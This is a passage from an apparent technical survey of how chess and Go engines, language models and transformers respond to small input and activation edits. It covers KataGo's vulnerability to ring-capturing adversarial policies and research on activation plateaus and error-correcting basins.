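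Stockfish also failed all four checks, including in a version with a hand-written evaluation and no neural network. That version's scores for the original and rotated boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.4% of cases, although its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's. This kind of inconsistency can therefore come from stopping a search early as well as from a network. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 replication that supports this explanation. Axel Martin and colleagues reproduced earlier inconsistencies in Stockfish at a search depth of 10 moves, counting each player's turn as one. With deeper searches the engine became much more consistent, and for each position there was a depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

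### Language models as chess evaluators

Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six language models, which they queried in late November 2025. They first posted the study that December, and the results below come from a revision of November 2026. The models received each position as a line of text in a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row from the top of the board. This is how it writes the opening example, followed by its left-right mirror image:

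```
q3k3/8/8/1N6/8/8/5PPP/6K1 w - - 0 1
3k3q/8/8/6N1/8/8/PPP5/1K6 w - - 0 1
```

In the text for each chess position, digits stand for runs of empty squares. Much of the text changes in the second position, but the only change to the game is that the fork is Nf7+ instead of Nc7+.

The models scored each position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with positive scores favouring White. Hu and colleagues counted a pair of equivalent positions as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight. Swapping the colours should change the score's sign but not its size. They also compared scores for positions given in the notation and in a prose description listing every piece, and they rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. The table gives the percentage of 500 pairs that were consistent in each test. Accuracy error is the average difference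 from Stockfish's score over five sets of positions.

| Model | Accuracy error (centipawns) | Colours swapped | Left-right mirror | Notation and prose | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 94.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 97.4% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 50.0% | 71.0% | 88.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 93.0% | 1.6% |
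| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 32.2% | 27.2% | 59.8% | 3.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 34.0% | 42.8% | 54.2% | 10.6% |

For one colour-swapped pair, Stockfish gave −447 for the original position and +425 for the swapped one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to reverse the sign and gave −450 for both, which was close to Stockfish's score for the original but favoured the wrong side in the swapped position. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and +150, which is perfectly consistent but far from Stockfish's score both times.

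All six models failed on rotated boards, and many of the failures began with misreading the position. Of the 3,000 answers about rotated boards, 1,367 contained no score, compared with 355 for the same boards before rotation. In nearly all of the 1,367, the model called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 it claimed that one side had more than one king, which was never true. In most of these positions, the white king stands on one of the top two rows, where the black king usually is. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to read the notation in its usual form, with Black's pieces first, but they couldn't look inside the models to check.

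GPT-5.1, by contrast, gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, but the two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 352 of them. Its average gap, 2,531 centipawns, was the largest of the six models. DeepSeek Chat's average was 997, but it covers only 32 pairs. In most of the others, DeepSeek either announced a forced mate or gave no score. Because the averages leave out such pairs, they make the model that answered most often look worst.

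The rotation test has other weaknesses. Hu and colleagues made the boards by playing random moves and removing the pawns, so even the originals looked strange. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original board allowed castling at some point and the rotated one didn't. But they kept only pairs in which Stockfish scored the two boards within 80 centipawns of each other, so the loss of castling is unlikely to explain gaps above 300 centipawns.

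On the other tests, the more accurate models were mostly also more consistent. Hu and colleagues ranked the models by their average gap, leaving out rotation but including pairs of positions one move apart. This ranking matched the ranking by accuracy, except that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the top two places. Part of the match may be arithmetic, since a model that tends to give extreme scores will have large errors on both measures. The shares in the table match the accuracy ranking less closely. DeepSeek Chat came fourth in accuracy but had the highest consistency on two of the tests. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by scoring every position as zero.

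Technical problems also affected some of the shares. Kimi K2 Turbo had 455 failed calls, almost all because of limits on how often the researchers could query it, and each one makes a pair count as not consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of output space 144 times. It was the only model that reasoned before answering, so the study can't show whether reasoning helps. The researchers asked each question only once, so they couldn't measure how much the answers vary when the input stays the same.

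### Tests of newer models

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in August 2026 on Go problems in which a player must save or kill a group of stones. A Go board looks the same from every side and its stones have no direction, so a rotation or reflection changes only the coordinates. They included rotated, reflected and colour-swapped boards to check whether the models rely on memorized positions or particular coordinates.

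These figures are much higher than those for rotated chess boards, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The models had to give one move in Go but a score in chess, and a rotated Go position doesn't look unusual, while a rotated chess position does. The models were also far from reliable on the original Go problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.0% of the easy ones when it could choose among four moves, but only 19.0% of the hard ones when it had to find the move itself. A model that is mostly guessing may change its answer after a rotation even if the rotation itself has no effect.

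*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, for models that choose a chess move from a picture of the board, mirroring 2,000 puzzles from left to right lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 4.0 percentage points. But a small drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers. If a model fails 110 puzzles after mirroring that it had solved before, and solves 100 that it had failed, its accuracy falls by only half a point while its result changes on 210 puzzles. Counting the pairs with matching answers, as Hu and colleagues did for scores, would reveal those changes.

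## Input changes that should alter the answer

The edits in the previous section did not change the correct answer. Edits that do change it are needed to test for the opposite error, in which a network keeps the same answer when it should change it. Go has many such edits, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

### One stone and one liberty

In Go, stones of the same colour that touch along the lines of the board form a chain. The empty points next to the chain are its liberties, and the opponent captures the chain by filling them all. Players call a move atari if it leaves an enemy chain with exactly one liberty, because it threatens to capture the chain on the next turn. A chain with two liberties can't be captured on the next turn, so moving one stone can create or remove an atari.

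Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 pairs of positions around this condition. The two boards in a pair differ only in where one stone stands. On the first, a certain move gives atari and the opponent has to answer it. On the second, the threatened group has an extra liberty, so the same move isn't atari and the opponent can play elsewhere. With 1,000 simulations, KataGo gives the player an average 48.0% chance of winning after the move on the first board and 4.6% on the second. Because the researchers selected pairs in which KataGo's evaluations differed in this way, these figures show how much the edit matters, but not how often KataGo would miss such an edit.

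Researchers tested LoGos, a seven-billion-parameter language model for Go, after training it further to label moves with Go terms and predict the chance of winning.

| Label on the first board | Label on the second board | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Not atari (both correct) | 14.6% |
| Atari | Atari | 58.1% |
| Not atari | Not atari | 25.8% |
| Not atari | Atari (both wrong) | 1.5% |

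The model's main error is keeping the same label when the condition has changed. It changed its label in only 16.1% of pairs, though about nine in ten of those changes were in the right direction. Random guessing would get both labels right in 25% of pairs. The problem is hard to see from the model's accuracy on individual boards, which is 56.5%.

The model's predicted chances of winning had a similar fault. Most were close to 0% or 100%, so Chen and colleagues compared two moves only when the predictions fell on opposite sides of 50%. On the second board of each pair, that left 87 comparisons between the move that no longer gives atari and a much better move elsewhere. The model preferred the better move in only 19.5% of them. It preferred the worse move more often when it had also labelled that move as atari, though the researchers didn't test whether the label causes the preference. The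 study covers only this one small model.

The model also recognized real ataris less often when the threatened group was larger, with the rate falling from 69.8% for two stones to 58.0% for five or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble identifying larger groups and tracking their liberties.

### When a chain closes into a ring

KataGo, a far stronger player, misjudges large chains of one particular shape. In these diagrams, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point. We assume that White's outer stones are safe and that White controls everything beyond the edges.

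```
      A ring                An open chain

O O O O O O O O O         O O O O O O O O O
O X X X X X X X O         O O X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O         O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X .         O X O . O . O X .
O X O O O O O X O         O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O         O X X X X X X X O
O O O O . O O O O         O O O O . O O O O
```

In both diagrams, the black chain has two liberties, one on the right and one at the bottom. White's inner group has two separate empty points, or eyes. Black can't fill either one, because the stone would have no liberties, so Black can't capture the group. White can capture the black chain by filling its two liberties, and Black can't prevent it. The only difference is that the top left stone of the ring has changed colour in the right diagram, which breaks the ring without letting the inner group out.

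Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo by playing against it. The attacking program won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. Even amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to form a ring around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the program's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

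In one of these games, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move until the attacker played move 189. That move turned KataGo's won position into a lost one, and KataGo played on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovering. In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its error here is failing to respond to a stone that matters, which is the opposite of its error with meaningless stones.

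Search corrects some of these errors. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win but chose a wrong move with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Editing the ring while keeping the answer

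Wang and colleagues also tested how the network alone responds to a ring. They made three pairs of positions, each with a complete ring on one board and a broken or incomplete one on the other. The first pair comes from a real game, and its boards differ in the colour of a single stone, as in the diagrams above. In the second pair, which was composed, two neighbouring stones swap colours. In the third, adapted from another game, one stone moves by one point.

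Wang and colleagues chose the edits to preserve the answer. The liberties, the fate of every group and the best moves stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point. They report that many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards in each of the first two pairs dramatically differently, but they don't give the values.

Together with the games, this means KataGo makes both kinds of error on rings. Its evaluation hardly changes when the opponent plays the stone that dooms the ring, but it changes a lot when an edit breaks a ring whose fate is already settled.

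Wang and colleagues used the same pairs to look for the error in the activations. Each layer of this version of KataGo has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid of activations covering the board. Breaking the ring changed two channels in layer 26 across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The two channels changed less in the pair where the ring was safe anyway. In a control pair, where the ring was broken both before and after the edit, the two channels behaved normally.

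Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of KataGo on the ring from the real game. The last two versions had trained on positions with rings, as described below. Their activations were close to those of the older versions in the first ten or so layers, but differed sharply from about layer 21 onward. The same two channels in layer 26 stood out again, and training on rings had changed their activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

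This suggests that the two channels are involved in the error, but the evidence comes from a few hand-picked positions, and the researchers didn't patch the channels to see whether the evaluation would change. They also point out that differences appear before layer 26, so the error may begin earlier. The network may not be detecting an exact ring, since in some games KataGo also seemed to misjudge rings with one stone missing.

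### Counting the same liberty twice

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online article about the attack. Like AlphaZero's, KataGo's network uses convolutions, so information passes only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain, each stone could add its own liberties to the number reported from one side and pass the total on to the other. In symbols, the count at stone i after t steps would be

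count(i, t) = ℓ_i + Σ_{k=1..t} (ℓ_{i+k} + ℓ_{i−k})

where ℓ_i is the number of liberties next to stone i, and the other terms come from the stones on either side of it.

On the open chain in the diagram, the sum stops at the two ends, so the total at every stone is two, which is correct. On the ring, the messages keep circulating. The ring has 20 stones, so after 20 steps the total at a stone with no liberties of its own is four, because it includes each of the two liberties once from each direction. After 40 steps the total is eight. A chain with eight liberties is usually much safer than one with two, which would explain KataGo's confidence.

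Wu estimates that large, dangerous rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails only on rings would work almost all the time, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated one. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right.

Breaking a ring usually removes the error, even if the inner group is still enclosed, and this is the best evidence that the error is connected with rings. It doesn't show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's input already includes liberty counts from a separate hand-written routine, so the network doesn't need to work out how many liberties a chain has now. It would still have to judge how many each side can gain or lose as the fight goes on.

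Rings also can't explain every misjudged group. Partway through training, the attacking program was beating KataGo's network without search by capturing large chains with few liberties, and most of these chains weren't rings. That earlier method failed when KataGo used a moderate amount of search.

Convolutions aren't necessary for the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program whose network is a vision transformer, which lets every point on the board receive information from every other point in a single layer. With enough search, the program played at about the level of the best humans. An attacking program still beat it 78% of the time by capturing rings of stones, even when the transformer program used 65,536 simulations per move.

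A network's architecture may contribute to its errors on circular patterns. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer blocks in one network. Its average squared error on circular patterns was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the earlier design, and what the researchers call the attack probability fell from 70.44% to 23.91%.

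There is better evidence that the rarity of rings in training is a cause. KataGo's developers began a small share of its training games from positions with rings, and within two months its evaluations of many such positions improved. The network can therefore learn to handle at least some rings.

### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022, at first in 0.08% of games and later in a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks almost always beat the original attacking program. Tseng and colleagues trained new attacking programs against this defence to see whether it would work against other attacks.

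They also tried a stronger defence. They trained a version of KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved version, and repeated this for nine rounds. The table includes their vision transformer for comparison.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
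| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences have made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked, reports that the 65% in the first row falls to 27% when KataGo uses 65,536 simulations. Training the last attacker in the nine-round series took about a quarter of the computing power used for the defended program. But each defence taught the network to handle the rings it had seen, and it still misjudged other rings that humans find no harder.

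Wu makes a similar point in a comment on a LessWrong post of *Beyond the Board*. Fights around a ring vary in the ring's size, each side's liberties, the eyes, and whether the inner group is alive. Ordinary games contain plenty of complicated races to capture, but what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over well enough to rings. A network that had learned a general rule for liberties should need few examples of each new shape.

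The gift attack depends on another discrete condition, the superko rule. Most versions of Go have this rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position. In the attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a shape where it would normally capture one back, but the rule makes that recapture illegal. KataGo's input specifies the rule and marks the moves it forbids. Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions didn't vary when he changed the superko rule, even though the rule reverses the result.

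He suspects that the network overgeneralizes, because the choice of superko rule almost never matters and the same shape is harmless in most games. He doesn't give figures for this test, but it is a direct example of the network not responding to an edit that changes the answer. Search fixes this mistake more easily than it fixes mistakes about rings, because the consequences appear within two or three moves.

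The newest KataGo network in these experiments is from May 2024. The experiments show that the weakness persisted after about a year and a half of training on rings, but not how vulnerable later networks are.

### Adding a random stone throughout a game

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo's evaluations to study how strongly different parts of a Go board depend on each other. KataGo's ownership map gives each point a value between −1 and 1 for who is likely to control it at the end of the game. The researchers placed a stone for the player to move on a random empty point, then measured how much the map changed around each group of stones and each contested area. They repeated this with many random stones.

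For two groups or areas i and j, the strength of the connection is

w(i, j) = F(d_ij) · |average of Δ_i Δ_j| · √(E_i E_j) / 19

Here Δ_i is the shift in ownership around i, F gets smaller as the distance d_ij grows, and E_i and E_j depend on liberties or the size of an area. If one stone shifts ownership by 0.3 around one group and by 0.2 around another, the product of the shifts is 0.06. If it affects only one group, the product is zero. Cerioli and colleagues put all the connections into a matrix and call its largest eigenvalue strategic tension. It therefore measures how strongly changes in different places occur together, and doesn't directly measure how much the evaluation changes.

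Tension rises during the opening, peaks in the middle of the game and falls as groups become settled. Games of random moves have the highest tension for most of their length. Professional games since 2016, when AlphaGo defeated a top player, have more tension than earlier ones.

Much of this decline probably occurs because a random stone late in a game usually can't change who controls an area, so even a perfect evaluator would show little shift. But part of it comes from the formula, because F falls off faster with distance as the board fills. For two groups five points apart, F drops from about 0.63 with 361 legal moves to about 0.41 with 100. Cerioli and colleagues report that changing this distance scale alters the size of the tension but not its general course over a game.

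The ownership map also contains KataGo's errors. A stone that dooms a ring should change the ownership of the whole ring, but if KataGo still predicts that the ring is safe, the map will barely change and the measured tension will be too low. KataGo could also wrongly predict a change in ownership, which would add tension where nothing is at stake. This error may be more common in random games, which look very different from the games KataGo trained on. In one example, KataGo used 100 simulations for the original board and only 10 for each board with an added stone, so some of the change in ownership may come from the shorter search.

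Cerioli and colleagues checked the ownership maps against Leela Zero, which helps rule out errors that only KataGo makes. But Wu found that Leela Zero also badly misjudges rings, so the two programs could agree because they share an error. Cerioli and colleagues' measure is more convincing for comparing many ordinary games than for deciding how sensitive any single position is.

### Legal moves and good moves on unusual chess boards

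Rings are rare in Go training because players seldom make them. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) deliberately created a similar gap in chess training. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose the move that Stockfish considers best. From about 528 million training positions, they removed the 2.5 million in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, or two bishops on the same colour of square. They then tested the network on such boards and on shuffled starting positions, without using search or blocking illegal moves.

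| Boards | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
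| Composed boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network still chose a legal move in most positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so it can't simply be repeating moves from familiar boards. It made only four illegal moves on the 1,000 unusual puzzles, all with pinned pieces. Since 342 of those puzzles had a pinned piece on the board, the network usually avoided this error. The same error was common in the attacks on chess networks described earlier.

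Move quality is harder to compare across the table. The puzzles give the fairest comparison because each normally has only one good move, and the unusual pieces lower the network's score on them by less than three percentage points. At the start of a game, many moves are about equally good, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake. On the boards with many knights, White has such a large advantage that many moves should win, so even 2.0% may make the network look worse than it is.

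Whole games are a better test of quality. In ordinary chess, the network ranked between levels 2 and 3 of Stockfish, whose strength can be set from 0 to 20. In Chess960, it ranked between levels 0 and 1, although 99.36% of its moves were legal. Its Lichess ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar openings and so play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish calculates the same way in both.

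These tests compare different sets of boards rather than a board and an edited copy of it. They show that the network applies the rules of movement to unfamiliar positions, but not whether it chooses a different move when shifting one piece changes the correct answer.

The researchers also tested the network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants. It won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but in its results table, 76 is the total for both colours.) The network could have done slightly better as Black without recognizing the new goal, because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too.

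## Perturbing the activations inside language models

Moving a chess piece or a Go stone changes the input in a single jump, so it shows whether the output changes, but not whether the change is gradual or abrupt. Activations are numbers, so an experimenter can also set them to values between those of two inputs and measure the output at each step. If the output changes in proportion, the network is treating the difference between the inputs as a matter of degree. If the output stays the same, switches over a short range and then stays the same again, the network is behaving as if a condition had gone from false to true. The experiments below change activations gradually inside language models, unlike the look-ahead experiments on Leela.

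### From one prompt to another in small steps

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. In one pair, the first prompt is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ends with "in" instead. The model's top prediction for the next word is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second.

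The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last word after the first layer, which gives one vector A for the first prompt and another, B, for the second. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced A with a point on the line between A and B, and let the remaining layers finish. They did this for 50 values of α between 0 and 1 and measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F is the residual stream after the last layer. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve start at 0 and end at 1.

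For three pairs with clearly different continuations, the curve was flat near both ends and rose steeply somewhere in between. The difference in logits between the two top predictions showed the same pattern, so the jump affects which word the model predicts. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves. The researchers take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. But two activations in the same flat region should give almost the same output, and the curves can't show whether they did, because dividing by d(1) removes the size of the total change. A straight curve could also mean that the output moves steadily over a considerable distance.

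They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models. The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and became steeper during training. The researchers also coloured flat slices through activation space according to which of three real activations gave the most similar output. The colours blended smoothly before training and formed separate blocks with narrow borders afterwards. The researchers report similar results for several other model families, except Gemma. Starting from layer 7 instead of layer 1 made the curves smoother but left a clear jump.

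An untrained model has the same layers, clipping and rescaling steps as a trained one. Since its curves are nearly straight, the architecture alone doesn't produce the jumps.

### One boundary and hundreds of switches

A network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is piecewise linear. Its output changes linearly with its input until a unit switches on or off, which starts a new piece. The stable regions might simply be these pieces.

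The regions where a model's output stays nearly constant are much larger than the regions where no gate changes sign. Gates control how much of each neuron's signal gets through. In the smallest Qwen2 model, Janiak and colleagues counted the last-layer gates whose sign differed between the two ends of a path through activation space. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had switched, while the output seemed to cross only one boundary. The count is a lower limit because it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that switched and then switched back.

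No single neuron's threshold therefore marks the boundary, but more neurons switch near it. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, measured how many neurons switched per unit of distance along such a path in GPT-2 Large. In most layers, the number rose moderately where the output jumped and not elsewhere on the path.

### Plateaus around real activations

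These experiments began with a prediction about superposition, the idea that networks encode more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also slightly activates others. This interference could grow from layer to layer if nothing removed it. A network that computes in superposition should therefore suppress small disturbances, a behavior researchers call error correction.

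Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took the smallest GPT-2's activation at the last token of a real text and rotated it in random directions, keeping its length constant. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They began to change immediately when the rotation started instead from a random vector drawn to match the mean of real activations and the correlations between their dimensions. A real activation therefore sits on a plateau, where small changes have little effect on the output, and matching these simple statistics isn't enough to create one.

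Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge a less interesting explanation, that GPT-2 simply behaves strangely on activations it never encounters. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and combined such directions into new activations. These did not have plateaus like those of real activations. Either the directions aren't quite the network's own features, or a plateau needs combinations of features that occur in real text.

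Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction. That would fit error correction, because such a push concentrates on fewer features. But Lee and Heimersheim developed a better baseline for the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), and Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report that the new baseline may explain most of the difference.

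### Which directions get through

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to this question with a stricter test. Their main experiments changed activations after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the residual stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. They rotated each activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

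a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d

Here d has length 1 and is at right angles to a, so the activation's length stays the same. The plateau ends at the angle where the response passes a threshold, which is half the largest response along the less responsive of the two directions being compared.

They built candidate features from contrasting prompts. For gender, for instance, they averaged the difference between the activations for "He ran home" and "She ran home" over many such pairs. The test was whether the network responds more readily to one such direction than to a mixture of two. If x and y are the distances moved along the two directions when the plateau ends, and x₀ and y₀ are the distances needed along each direction alone, the researchers fit

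(x / x₀)^p + (y / y₀)^p = 1

When p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters once each direction has been rescaled. As p grows, each direction comes closer to having its own independent threshold. If either direction alone ends the plateau at a distance of 1, an even mixture of the two ends it at 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 for p = 2 and 1.41 for fully independent thresholds. The last column of the table uses this formula with the median p.

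| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO (found by searching for large effects on later layers) | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
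| Main axes of variation | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The network damps mixtures of candidate features slightly more than the features themselves. In the researchers' main example, it also damps random directions more than either candidate feature. The directions in the fourth row are the strongest control, because they also come from differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models. As the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidate features, p fell steadily to 2.

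However, an extra 5% is much closer to no preference than to the 41% that independent thresholds would give. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the network's features. In a toy network whose features they knew exactly, moderately misaligning the directions lowered p from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6. But the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't use it to estimate how far off the directions in Gemma are. Early attempts to find features by searching for a high p also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

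These results are consistent with a network that filters out noise but lets features through. Such a filter could pass graded values, so the results don't show that features are discrete. Each feature would be discrete if the network restored it to standard values, as a digital circuit restores a slightly low voltage to a full 1. The results don't support this, since the candidate features are the directions the network damps least, and the fitted boundary marks only where the response crosses a threshold. To show restoration, one would have to push an activation along a feature by different amounts and find that later layers bring the feature to the same value each time.

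### Normalization, saturation and depth

Ordinary parts of a transformer could also produce a flat curve with a sharp step. For example, converting logits to probabilities could flatten the curve, because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the logits change. But Janiak and colleagues still found flat stretches when they measured the residual stream, before the model turns it into probabilities.

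Normalization is another possible explanation for the plateaus. The midpoint of a straight line between two vectors is closer to zero than the ends are, so after rescaling, the direction turns fastest in the middle. For two vectors of equal length at right angles, the direction has turned 18 degrees a quarter of the way along the line, compared with 22.5 degrees for a steady turn. This effect bends the curve slightly but is far too weak to create a plateau. Rotating from one vector to the other at constant length avoids the uneven turning at the starting layer, but not in later layers.

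Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the interpolation on a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. The curves were almost identical, so this model doesn't need the rescaling step to produce plateaus. However, it was originally trained with normalization, and its weights may still reflect that training.

Attention could also produce plateaus, because it turns scores into weights that level off near 0 and 1. To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs in each layer, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the outputs of one or the other at their average over the whole path. The plateaus remained when they fixed the attention outputs but vanished when they fixed the MLP outputs.

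So flattening inside the MLPs contributes to the plateaus. The plateaus also build up gradually, with each layer making the flat parts flatter and the step between them steeper. A simple function shows how small effects at each layer can compound into a sharp step. Suppose each layer turns a value x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and has a slope of only 1.5 at the midpoint. One layer turns 0.4 into 0.35, only slightly closer to 0. After six layers the value is 0.002, and the slope at the midpoint has grown to more than 11.

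In this example no single layer contains an on-off switch, but the whole stack behaves almost like one. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar contrast between one layer and several. They moved activations of constant length around circles in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. At each point, they measured how fast the output changed with the angle. The layers squeeze nearby activations together where this speed is low and pull them apart where it is high.

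After several layers, pairs of real activations usually lay in separate low-speed basins, with a high-speed barrier between them. Pairs of artificial activations generally shared a basin. Some artificial activations had the same mean and correlations as real ones, and others were made by shuffling real values separately within each dimension. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair between 94% and more than 99% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation. Across a single layer, speeds did not differ significantly between real and artificial activations.

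These controls make it unlikely that plateaus are only a side effect of saturation or normalization. Training creates the plateaus, and the barriers depend on more than the simple statistics of the activations. The theoretical bias towards functions whose output rarely changes might explain wide plateaus in general, but it doesn't explain why the boundaries fall between real activations.

### Basins for languages and refusals

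Some of the boundaries separate one language from another. Finlayson and colleagues rotated activations from Wikipedia articles along directions that separate English from Chinese and English from Greek. In a Llama model, they found one basin for each language. The English basin was the largest, and activations from each language fell in that language's basin. As they rotated an activation from English towards Chinese, the predicted next token usually changed script when the activation entered the Chinese basin.

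The researchers also tested whether the basins help to steer a model from English to Chinese. With a push of one fixed strength, chosen on separate text, the model's top prediction was a Chinese token for 68.1% of 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia. Choosing the strength for each token so that the push ended at the lowest point of the next basin raised the share to 69.1%. On other web text, the share rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. The gains are statistically reliable, but small enough that a fixed push seems to produce most of the effect. They are better evidence that the basins are in roughly the right places than that a model depends on them to choose a language.

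A few examples involving refusals showed a similar effect. When the researchers pushed only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the basin for refusals, the model refused to answer, and most of the following tokens stayed in that basin. A single push changed the rest of the response, much as the edits to Othello-GPT's encoded board changed a whole set of legal moves. But later tokens also depend on the words already written, so their staying in the basin doesn't show that the activations sustain the refusal on their own.

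### On-off patterns in a feed-forward layer

If MLPs create the plateaus, their neurons may show more directly whether the computation is on-off or graded. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Peter Balogh (2026) argues that the computation is both, because on-off neurons determine which tokens need special processing and graded signals carry the content. He studied the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

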